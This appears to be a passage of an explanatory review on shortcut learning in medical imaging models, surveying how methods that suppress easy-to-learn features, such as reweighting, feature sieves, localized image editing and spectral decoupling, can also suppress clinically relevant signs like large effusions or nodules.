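# Shortcut-learning mitigation in clinical machine learning and its effect on clinically relevant features

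## What a shortcut is in diagnosis, and how models are kept from using it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its answers on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't a sign of it. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) describes a much-cited medical case in which a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on watermarks that identified the hospital, whereas a radiologist would have looked at the lungs. The watermarks helped because some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others. This shortcut is useless at a hospital whose X-rays have a different watermark or none.

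Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a hospital's identity can contribute to a model's measured performance. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the films counted as pneumonia, with films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861. A network trained on the pooled films reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana.

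The Indiana films included just 39 cases of pneumonia, so that last figure is rough. Zech and colleagues also ran a more informative, controlled version of the experiment, with training sets that differed only in the prevalence of pneumonia at each of the two hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

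Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital each film came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH films. Heatmaps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the token. It could have used other parts of the image, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital.

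Bigger models still use shortcuts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers prompted an image-and-text model to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

### A definition and a causal graph

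In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) define shortcuts as input features that are easy to represent and that predict the label (here, the diagnosis) in the training data, but whose association with the label changes when the data shift in some relevant way. A network picks up such features because they are easy to represent.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three competing definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. In medicine, a feature can meet one definition but not another. Zech and colleagues point out that some cues arise from medical practice everywhere. A chest tube accompanies a treated pneumothorax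 (air between the lung and the chest wall) in any hospital, so a model that relies on the tube may transfer well between hospitals and still miss the untreated patient in the emergency department. A change of "setting" therefore has to include a change in the stage of care.

In Makar and colleagues' causal graph, arrows run from the disease and the cue to the image, because both affect what it shows. A dashed line, rather than an arrow, connects the disease and the cue. It represents a confounder, a third factor that influences both. In the pneumonia example, the confounder is the hospital, which determines how sick its patients are and which token appears in the corner of the film.

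Write Y for the disease, V for the cue, X for the image and X* for whatever in the image the disease itself has shaped. The graph then splits the data into four factors:

P(X | X*, V) · P(X* | Y) · P(Y) · P(V | Y)

Only the last factor, how often the cue appears among the sick and among the healthy, changes when the model moves to a new setting. This change can alter the expected error of a predictor that uses V, but not of one that uses X* alone.

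The graph is an assumption that has to be justified for each cue. A chest drain does not fit well, because the disease leads a doctor to insert the drain. If a cue itself raises the risk of disease, the graph would need an arrow from the cue to the disease.

### Why networks pick up the easy feature

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in artificial data with two features. One feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other agreed 85% of the time, but the researchers amplified it 64-fold in the input. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so they measured only the reliance beyond that ideal. Their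 networks relied too heavily on the amplified, less predictive feature. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the information, making the circle bigger was enough to produce the same bias. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and extra depth made it worse.

Simplicity, like size, makes a feature more available. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the features that are easiest to learn, even when harder ones predict as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the standard demonstration. It defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two classes using that feature alone. A simple feature needs only one piece, while a complex feature along which the classes alternate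 in five bands, for example, needs four.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with 249 complex features and one simple feature, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they replaced the values of chosen features with random draws unrelated to the label and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric related to the AUROC. The score stayed at 1.0 when they randomized all 249 complex features, but fell to 0.5, which is chance, when they randomized the simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, and did so with full accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature. In a further experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every complex feature was still perfect. The networks still used the simple feature, which left them with a 5% error.

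These are toy datasets, and extending the findings to medicine depends on Shah and colleagues' hypothesis that spurious features are simple. Training details also affect which features a network relies on. Li and colleagues found that a network learning to classify coloured digits picked up colour first, and that the digit's identity came to dominate later. In their theory, training on small random batches favours the correct feature, while training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, but the theory assumes that each kind of feature has a separate subnetwork.

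### Simple or complex, relevant or not

A feature is clinically relevant if the mechanism of the disease, or of its risk, links the feature to the diagnosis. Both relevant and irrelevant features can be simple or complex, and all four combinations occur in chest X-rays.

| | Clinically relevant | Not clinically relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | A large pleural effusion: fluid around the lung that whitens much of one side of the chest | A hospital's metal token in the corner of the film; a chest drain |
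| **Complex** | A small pneumothorax, visible only as a faint line near the edge of the lung | Traces of a hospital's scanner and image processing, spread across the film |

A large effusion is among the easiest things to see on a chest film, and it is also a valid sign of disease. A method that suppresses whatever is easy to learn will therefore suppress the effusion along with the token.

The bottom right cell is the least certain, because the table depends on how easy a feature is for the network, which can differ from how easy it is for a radiologist. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) includes a test shortcut made of faint noise over the whole picture, which people can barely see. Yet *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that uniform noise emerges in the earlier layers of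 a network, while a red square emerges only in the later ones. Some scanner traces may well belong in the top row, then.

Deciding whether a feature is clinically relevant takes knowledge beyond the training data. A token and a lung shadow can have the same correlation with the diagnosis and be equally easy to extract, and a model built on either will do well on held-out films from the same source. Data from several hospitals help, since a developer can look for associations that hold in all of them. But somebody has to decide which hospitals to compare, and a shortcut such as the chest tube would still pass this test. Makar and colleagues likewise say of their own method that choosing what to exclude "requires judgment about the problem domain".

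### The families of methods

Mitigation is any change to the data, the training or the finished model that aims to reduce the model's reliance on a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) sorts mitigation methods by whether they act before, during or after training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) gives a longer list. Most methods belong to one of six families.

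- Changing the data: developers repeat the rare combinations of disease and cue, mask the cue out of the images, or generate new images in which the two no longer go together.
- Reweighting cases: each training image counts in proportion to P(Y)P(V)/P(Y,V), in the version that Makar and colleagues use, so that rare combinations of disease and cue count for more.
- Penalising features: the training objective includes a cost for relying on features that somebody has marked as suspect.
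- Removing information from the representation, which is the list of numbers that a network's encoder computes from an image: training alters the encoder until a second classifier can no longer predict the cue from those numbers.
- Editing a finished model: developers prune the neurons that carry the cue, or retrain only the classification head, the last layer or layers, which turn the representation into a prediction.
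- Recalibrating the output: Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network as it is and rescale its scores separately for patients with and without the cue, as though the disease were equally common in both groups.

Each has its own drawbacks. Suppose that half the patients are ill, half the films carry the cue, and the presence of the cue matches the presence of illness in nine films out of ten. The formula then gives each mismatched film nine times the weight of a matched one, so a few unusual patients can sway the result. Makar and colleagues add a penalty on the representation partly to make the result more stable.

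Every family of methods also needs a criterion for what to suppress. A method may suppress whatever a deliberately low-capacity network can learn, anything missing from an expert's list, anything that predicts a named attribute such as sex, or a certain direction inside the representation. Each of these criteria is only a proxy for clinical irrelevance.

### Test sets that expose a shortcut

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a model that relies on the shortcut still scores well on it. To expose the shortcut, testers sort patients into four groups by whether they have the disease and whether the cue is present. Diseased patients with the cue and healthy patients without it are aligned cases, where the shortcut gives the right label. The other two groups are misaligned cases, where it gives the wrong label. An aligned test set contains only aligned cases,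 a balanced set contains all four groups in equal numbers, and an inverted set contains only misaligned cases.

A model that used only the disease would have about the same AUROC on all three sets, while one that used only the cue would score 1 on the aligned set, 0.5 on the balanced set and 0 on the inverted set. Real models fall in between. The balanced set is the hardest to interpret, since a middling score could come from a model that relies on the cue or from a weak model that ignores it.

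Palepu and Beam ran a test of this kind with watermarks they made themselves. They assigned a symbol to each of five chest findings and stamped symbols on 90% of the training images. The stamps matched the findings 90% of the time. The table gives the average AUROC over the five findings for a network trained on the stamped images and for one trained on clean images.

| Test images | Trained on stamped images | Trained on clean images |
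|---|---|---|
| Symbol only on images with the finding (aligned) | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| No symbols | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Symbol only on images without the finding (inverted) | 0.001 | 0.865 |

Surprisingly, the network with the shortcut did as well as the clean one on unmarked images (middle row), so it had learned the real signs but did not use them when a symbol was present. This effect is milder than the one Shah and colleagues saw, probably because one training image in ten had no symbol and the network needed another way to classify those images. Even after further training on a small set of clean X-rays, the network still relied on the shortcut and scored only 0.012 on the inverted set.

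Naturally occurring cues give less extreme numbers. With chest drains as the cue for pneumothorax, Kina and Petersen report 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on misaligned ones for a network with standard training. Standard training minimizes average error and does nothing about shortcuts.

Sorting patients like this requires a record of who has the cue. Without one, testers use data from another hospital instead. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their models lost half of their predictive performance when tested this way. But such a drop may have other causes, because labelling rules and the mix of patients also differ between hospitals. The test also can't detect a cue that both hospitals share.

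The gap between aligned and inverted scores measures how much a model relies on the cue, not how well it recognises the disease, so a method can close the gap while lowering both scores. In an X-ray experiment with patient sex as the cue, Makar and colleagues compared test data that kept the training correlation with test data that lacked it. Standard training scored 0.71 and 0.62. A mitigation method called Rex scored 0.60 and 0.57, which nearly closed the gap, but both scores were closer to chance. A loss of clinically relevant signal caused by mitigation is called over-suppression, and a tester who looks only at the gap will mistake it for success.

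## Suppressing whatever is easy to learn

Developers often don't know which cues a model will misuse, so some methods steer the network away from whatever is easy to learn instead of relying on a list of cues. The reasoning is that, because of simplicity bias, the features most likely to mislead a network are ones it can learn easily. Researchers published several of these methods between 2021 and 2023. Depending on the method, a feature counts as easy if a small network can learn it, a large network learns it first, an early layer has already extracted it, or it fits into a small patch of the image. None of these tests requires medical knowledge, which makes them easy to apply, but their main failure is that they can't distinguish a shortcut from a clinically relevant feature that is also easy to learn.

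### Discounting what a small network can learn

The earliest of these methods, from 2021, is based on the argument that a trivial solution to a hard problem is probably too good to be true. Object recognition, for example, took millions of years to evolve, and engineers worked on it for decades. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* turns this argument into a training procedure with two networks.

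The small network has a single convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer, so it can learn little beyond colours and simple local patterns. It trains first. Each training image x with label y then gets the weight

w = 1 − p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the small network assigns to the right label. An image that the small network classifies correctly with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05, and one that it gets wrong with the same confidence gets 0.95. The large network trains next, on the same images. The procedure multiplies each image's loss by its weight and divides by the sum of the weights in the current batch.

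The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes and added an artificial shortcut to 30% of the training images. The shortcut was either a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or the faint noise mentioned earlier. After standard training, the large network did very well on aligned images and badly on inverted ones. After weighted training, its accuracy was about equally high on aligned, inverted and unmarked images.

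They also ran a control in which a second large network supplied the weights instead of the small one. To test whether the weights separated marked images from unmarked ones, they fitted a simple classifier to them. It was right for 91.53% of images with the small network's weights and 70.02% with the large network's. Because 70% of the images were unmarked, calling every image unmarked would do just as well as the second result, so the large network's weights carried practically no information about the shortcut. Training with those weights gave lower accuracy than standard training on both aligned and unmarked images, and the trained network still relied on the shortcut. The large network supplying the weights had enough capacity to learn what a frog looks like, so its weights also discounted good pictures of frogs, an example of over-suppression in a non-medical setting.

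A milder version of the problem appeared even with the small network. The researchers combined the gain on inverted images with the loss on unmarked ones for each pair of classes, and found that the net benefit was smaller for pairs that were easier to tell apart. They suggest that for an easy pair such as frog and ship, the small network may have learned some real features of the classes. They concede that no simple procedure guarantees the right capacity, and that the choice depends on beliefs about the problem.

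A low-capacity network can also help detect shortcuts. On digits whose colour revealed the answer, an even simpler network, with no hidden layers, scored 0.970 and the large network 0.999, a suspiciously small difference. The large network scored only 0.384 on uncoloured digits. The researchers say they would distrust a one-layer network that classified medical images successfully, and that such a network could therefore supply the weights.

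That suggestion is the weak point in the argument. The paper asserts that all shortcuts are simple, which does not imply that all simple features are shortcuts. The missing step is the claim that hard problems have no trivial solutions. This may be true of diagnosis as a whole, but in some patients the disease is obvious.

### An invented example with three kinds of pneumothorax

The following numbers are made up, but the weights follow the published formula. Suppose a training set contains 300 patients with a pneumothorax, of whom 100 have a chest drain, 100 have no drain and a large, obvious lung collapse, and 100 have no drain and a subtle collapse. The small network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 in the first two groups and 0.6 in the third.

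| 100 patients with | Probability of the right label | Weight of each | Group counts as | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chest drain | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 cases | 10% |
| A large, obvious pneumothorax | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 cases | 10% |
| A subtle pneumothorax | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40 cases | 80% |

Each group makes up a third of the diseased patients, but after weighting, those with obvious disease count as little as those with a drain. The formula uses one probability per image, and that probability is the same whether the small network detected a drain or a collapsed lung. Dividing by the batch total doesn't help, because it scales all three groups equally.

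The amount of harm depends on what the obvious and subtle cases have in common. If both show the same sign, such as the visible edge of the lung, the large network can learn it from the subtle cases and still recognise the obvious ones. But a large pneumothorax can also have signs that subtle cases lack, such as a heart pushed towards the other side of the chest, which is an emergency. The network would have to learn that sign from images weighted an eighth as heavily as the subtle ones.

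The weighting does reduce reliance on the drain. Suppose 100 healthy patients have one, perhaps because their lung has already re-expanded. If the small network gives the label "healthy" a probability of only 0.05 for each, together they count as 95 cases, and training strongly penalizes the large network for relying on drains. This benefit comes from the misaligned cases. Any weight computed from the small network's confidence also discounts obvious disease, which adds nothing to the benefit.

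### Training a second time on the mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a network's mistakes instead of its confidence, and does not use a deliberately small network. The method first trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes through the data and collects every training image that it still misclassifies. Stopping early is essential because the network might otherwise memorise the training data and leave no mistakes to collect. A final network then trains on the full dataset, with each misclassified image appearing λ times and every other image once. The method treats whatever the first network has learned by the time it stops as easy.

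In the invented example, a probability of 0.6 still gives the right answer, so none of the 300 patients would be on the list of mistakes and all would keep the same weight. If the first network had given the subtle cases a probability of 0.4, all 100 would be on the list. With λ set to 20, they would count as 2,000 cases, while the patients with a drain and those with obvious disease would still count as 100 each. The weights change more abruptly than in the earlier formula, but drains and obvious disease are still treated alike.

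Liu and colleagues tested the method on two image collections and two text collections, none of them medical. One image collection, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds, usually on matching backgrounds. Standard training was least accurate for water birds on land, and the method raised accuracy in that group from 72.6% to 86.7%. On a collection of celebrity faces, where few men are blond, accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.2% to 81.1%. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on the birds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on the faces. A method called group DRO, which needs a label for the cue on every training image, had higher accuracy in the worst groups, at 91.4% on the birds and 88.9% on the faces.

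The list of mistakes was a crude detector of shortcuts. On Waterbirds it caught 87.5% of the water birds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the list. Aligned cases of water birds on water were 2.4 times as common on the list as in the training data. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the rarity of water birds overall, at 23% of the images. When they removed the aligned water birds from the list, accuracy in the worst group dropped to 80.7%, so part of the benefit came from extra weight for the rarer class. Disease is usually the rarer class in medical data, so the list would probably contain many diseased patients whom the first network missed for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Giving these patients extra weight should help the network learn clinically relevant signs of disease.

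The method still requires someone to suspect the cue and record it, because Liu and colleagues chose λ and the stopping point with a validation set in which every image had a label for the cue. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on the birds and 40.6% on the faces, below standard training in both cases. Labeling a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, was enough to reach 86.9%, but a twentieth gave only 76.0%.

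Hospital archives seldom contain such records. Kina and Petersen had labels for chest drains on only part of CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to label the rest, then discarded every X-ray it labelled with low confidence. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 on a balanced test set of 60 images.

### Erasing features from the early layers

One X-ray can contain both a drain and a collapsed lung, and changing the weight of the whole image affects how much the network learns from both. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, intervened inside the network instead. They assumed that a network computes simple features in its early layers, and that these features spread through the later layers and crowd out complex ones. Their method, SiFer, alternates between two steps.

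- Identify: a small auxiliary classifier, attached to an early or middle layer, learns to predict the label from what that layer already contains. Its training signal does not flow back into the main network, so it cannot create features of its own.
- Erase: at regular intervals the auxiliary classifier stays fixed, and the layers below it change until it can only guess. With n classes, the target is a probability of 1/n for each, so for "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" the target is 0.5 and 0.5.

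The position and depth of the auxiliary classifier determine how complex a feature it can detect. Another setting controls how strongly the method erases the detected features.

Tiwari and Shenoy first tested this on two artificial datasets with two classes each. In one, either the shape or the colour of a digit was enough to identify the class. In the other, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either part was enough. They then scrambled one of the two features in the test images, so only the other still predicted the class. The table gives the accuracy when they tuned the sieve to favour the harder-to-learn feature. Chance accuracy is 50%.

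| Dataset | Only usable feature in the test images | Standard training | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Shape (harder) | 57.0% | 99.5% |
| Coloured digits | Colour (easier) | 92.2% | 58.1% |
| Digit with vehicle | Vehicle (harder) | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Digit with vehicle | Digit (easier) | 100% | 48.9% |

The sieve worked almost perfectly on the coloured digits. On the composite images it erased the digit, as intended, but accuracy at classifying the vehicle rose by only about four percentage points, which is within the spread between runs. Erasing an easy feature does not guarantee that the network will learn the hard one. If the digit had been a large pleural effusion, the network would have lost a valid sign and gained almost nothing.

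Results on natural photographs were better. Tiwari and Shenoy tested sieving on photographs of human activities in which the test images have unfamiliar backgrounds, such as climbing on ice instead of rock. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 65.8%. On a set of object photographs where texture is the usual shortcut, it rose from 90.8% to 97.8%, even though the test images came from the same source as the training images.

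Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a "simple" feature may be the best predictor in some datasets, so they chose the sieve's settings by the error on a validation set rather than by a fixed rule about simplicity. The validation set therefore determines which features the sieve suppresses, as they showed with the coloured digits. When they scrambled the shapes in the validation set, the tuned sieve did not suppress colour, and the network scored 99.6% using colour.

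This safeguard makes sense for an obvious effusion, which would be as useful in the validation films as in the training films. But it protects a hospital's metal token equally well if the validation films come from the same hospitals as the training films. The experiment on human activities suggests that this danger is not always serious, since the 65.8% score came from a validation set with the same misleading backgrounds as the training set. Using validation images from the test distribution raised the score to 72.1%.

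### Treating small regions as suspect

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, started from a different mark of simplicity. They supposed that real features tend to extend over much of an image, while shortcuts such as logos and lead markers are small. Their method places an image editor, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens produces a map A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that shows where to edit. Another part produces replacement content R. From the original image I, the lens then makes

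I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I

The classifier trains to lower its error on the edited image, and the lens trains to raise it, so the lens learns to paint over whatever the classifier depends on most. A penalty stops the lens from painting over everything. The penalty is zero while the average of A is below a limit ρ, and grows with the edited area above ρ. The classifier also receives an unedited copy of each image. Without this copy, training oscillated because the classifier stopped using the shortcut once the lens had removed it, and the lens then stopped removing it.

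The lens has one clear advantage over weighting, which is that it can still edit each image when every image contains the shortcut. Müller and colleagues point out that giving less weight to images with a shortcut may fail when a large share of the images have one. In the extreme case, every image has the shortcut and gets a weight of 0.05, and dividing by the batch total cancels the weights, so the procedure becomes standard training again.

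Müller and colleagues trained models on images with added shortcuts and measured accuracy on images without them. They used CIFAR-10 and grey-scale photographs of geese and pelicans, which they chose because the two classes look alike, as classes in medical images often do.

| Images | Shortcut in training | Without the lens | With the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
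| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Small logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Watermark across the whole image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovered most of the lost accuracy for the dots and the logo, but much less for the watermark, which covers a larger region. It also depended on a good guess at the limit ρ. For the dots whose position mattered, the best limit was about 2.5% of the image, roughly the area of a dot. With a much higher limit, the lens edited too much and accuracy on clean images fell. Someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is will have trouble guessing its size.

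The medical part of the study used chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia, and a limit of 0.25%. There was no version of the data without shortcuts, so Müller and colleagues could not measure whether diagnosis improved. They relied on heatmaps, in which the network's focus moved from text in the corners towards the lungs. These heatmaps can't show whether the network became any better at recognising the disease.

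The assumption about size is also doubtful for many diseases. A round lung nodule two centimetres across, which may be an early cancer, covers about 0.2% of a standard chest film of 35 by 43 centimetres. In a model for lung cancer with the same limit, the lens could paint out the whole nodule without penalty. Training would favour this because a good classifier depends on the nodule.

### When the easy feature is the right one

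More recent theory explains why ease of learning is such an unreliable guide to relevance. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), researchers studied a linear model with only two inputs. One has strength β<sub>c</sub> and always agrees with the label. The other, the cue, has strength β<sub>s</sub> and agrees with the label in a share α of the cases. They found that the model's behaviour on misaligned cases changes according to whether

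β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>

The two sides are the average products of each input with the label, with labels coded as +1 and −1. At the start of training, these averages determine how fast the model's reliance on each input grows. If the cue agrees with the disease in 90% of cases, reliance on the cue initially grows faster than reliance on the real sign when the cue is more than 1.25 times as strong. If the cue agrees in 75% of cases, the proportion Kina and Petersen used for chest drains in their training sets, it has to be more than twice as strong.

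A large effusion is a real sign of disease with a very high β<sub>c</sub>, so a model would learn it before almost any shortcut cue. A method that suppresses whatever the model learns first would therefore suppress the effusion and leave the shortcut cue in place.

Experiments with different training algorithms support the same conclusion. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent, which has a strong simplicity bias, with Muon, which learns several features at a more even pace. The images were of digits, with an extra pixel that also predicted the answer. Ordinary gradient descent generalised better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was brighter. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) compared a broader range of tasks and likewise found that performance tends to be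 highest when the strength of the bias suits the task.

What a network finds easy to learn also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which a complex feature takes more bits to describe than a simple one but may leave fewer errors to record. The length of the description doesn't depend on the number of cases, while the bits saved on errors grow with each additional case. A network therefore moves from a simple feature to a complex one only when the dataset is large enough for those savings to exceed the extra description length. For the same clinical task, the features that are easy to learn may differ between a small network trained on 2,000 X-rays and the same network trained on 200,000.

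Tissue imaging is a realistic case of an easy feature that is partly valid. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) compares networks for infrared images with networks for slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard dyes of pathology. In infrared images, the spectrum at each point is easy to learn and on its own gave an average accuracy of 82.6% on training data and 76.0% on test data. The researchers count these spectral features as causal because they carry over reasonably well, but they also find that the spectrum limits what else the networks learn. Because it explains most of the training cases, training puts little pressure on the networks to learn the structure of the tissue, and they fit the remaining cases with fragile features that apply to only a few samples. Erasing the spectrum would discard a useful signal, so a method that made the network learn more without deleting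 anything would suit this situation better.

### Making room for other features

Spectral decoupling, one such method, addresses a problem that *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, cases with that feature stop contributing to further learning.

This happens because of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Each case pushes the network's output towards the right label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that label. The too-good-to-be-true method uses the same expression as its weight, but here p comes from the network being trained and changes during training. If a network has learned to recognise drains and gives a drained pneumothorax a probability of 0.99, the image pushes with a strength of only 0.01 and does very little to teach the network to recognise the collapsed lung in the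 same picture.

Spectral decoupling adds a penalty on large outputs:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · ‖ŷ‖²

Here ŷ stands for the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. With a single output and λ = 0.01, the penalty offsets cross-entropy's push toward 1 once an easy case reaches a probability of about 0.97. The network can't keep reducing its loss by becoming more certain about one feature, so it still benefits from learning others. It can use a large effusion as much as before, which makes over-suppression much less likely than with erasure, but it can also still use a metal token.

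Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, tested the method by training networks to find prostate cancer in small tiles cut from H&E slides. They used slides from 30 patients at Helsinki University Hospital for training, tuning and the first tests. For comparison, they trained the same networks with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. They repeated each experiment five times.

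Three of the four test sets came from Helsinki and covered two scanners and a later group of 60 patients. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on these by 0.35, 1.0 and 3.6 percentage points, with larger gains on data less like the training data. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the fourth set, which came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

Colour seems to account for much of that last gain. When Pohjonen and colleagues adjusted the Dutch slides to match the staining in Helsinki, the networks with weight decay gained 7.5 points, although they remained behind those with spectral decoupling. In tests on Helsinki slides, spectral decoupling made the networks more tolerant of blurring (by up to 12.4 points) and of weaker eosin, but not of weaker haematoxylin. Tolerance of a change in scanner or dye is valuable, but it is different from ignoring a cue that predicts the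 diagnosis.

Pohjonen and colleagues tested for shortcuts directly by cutting 16 small squares out of some training tiles. They did this to 25% of the benign tiles and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so that the squares were associated with benign tissue. In the test set, every cancerous tile had squares and no benign tile did.

| Training | Accuracy | Share of cancerous tiles found |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
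| Spectral decoupling | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, with squares on every training tile | 87.5% | 83.2% |

The bottom row shows how well the network could do when the squares carried no information. Spectral decoupling closed more than half of the gap to that level, and since the network found more cancer, it was plainly still using the real signs. But this was the best case. The simple penalty above had no effect, and the result required a version with four adjustable numbers: a penalty strength and a target score for each class. Pohjonen and colleagues tuned all four on the test set, and even small changes to them reduced accuracy significantly. They present the experiment only as a demonstration that some control is possible.

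### The failure on COVID-19 X-rays

In the same study, Pohjonen and colleagues also examined a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from BIMCV, a Spanish collection in which patients with and without the infection came from the same medical centres. They then added PadChest, with over 67,000 uninfected patients from a single centre in Valencia. This gave the training set more than ten times as many X-rays, but a network could now do well by recognising where an X-ray came from. They tested all the networks on COVIDx, a compilation from several public sources.

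With BIMCV alone, the two training methods reached AUROCs of 0.812 and 0.778. With PadChest added, they reached 0.747 and 0.711. The paper is inconsistent about which method scored higher. Weight decay has the higher scores in the sentences that list the AUROCs, but spectral decoupling has them in the rest of the text and the figure caption, so the order in the list is probably a mistake. Either way, the extra films lowered the AUROC by 0.065 for one method and 0.067 for the other, so spectral decoupling did not protect against the new shortcut.

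Pohjonen and colleagues suspect that the source of a film was too easy to recognise, and they acknowledge that the method's gains elsewhere may come entirely from tolerance to changes in the images. They advise developers to remove obvious false correlations from the data first.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) later studied two easy cues in the same kind of data, contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, they call these shortcuts intrinsic because signs of disease also appear as differences in contrast. A method that erased every contrast feature would also erase the cloudy patches of an infected lung.

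They therefore built detectors for these two cues alone. They took 46,894 normal chest films, split them at random into two classes and altered the contrast or the sharpness of one class. Neither class contained disease, so a network could separate them only by the alteration. They then applied the detectors to collections of COVID-19 films. On BIMCV, the detectors separated infected from uninfected patients at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 for sharpness and 0.56 for contrast. On COVIDx, the AUROCs were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. This casts some doubt on COVIDx as a test set, since a network could score well on it by responding to sharpness, although Zhang and colleagues used a later download than Pohjonen and colleagues did.

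Zhang and colleagues then compared two ordinary networks trained on different data. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on test films from the same source, and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. The other was trained on a dataset of similar size from the US hospital group Henry Ford Health, in which infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. It scored 0.78 on its own test films and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the outside collections. The Henry Ford network could use contrast, however easy it was to learn, because the machine and its settings did not indicate who was infected in its training data.

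## Penalising features that experts have not listed

Developers can use medical knowledge to decide which features to penalise, regardless of how easy they are to learn. Experts list the signs of a disease, and the developer adds a penalty to the training objective for relying on anything else. The developer doesn't have to know what the shortcuts are, since they will not be on the list. A large pleural effusion is not penalised if a radiologist has listed it, however quickly the network learns it. The approach is weakened by the incompleteness of experts' lists.

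*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. If asked which features a model should use to identify COPD, most clinicians would mention overinflated lungs but miss saber-sheath trachea, a windpipe that is narrow from side to side and wide from front to back. An earlier model had identified this feature as relevant. *Efficacy of Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Therapy* describes a patient with severe COPD who has it.

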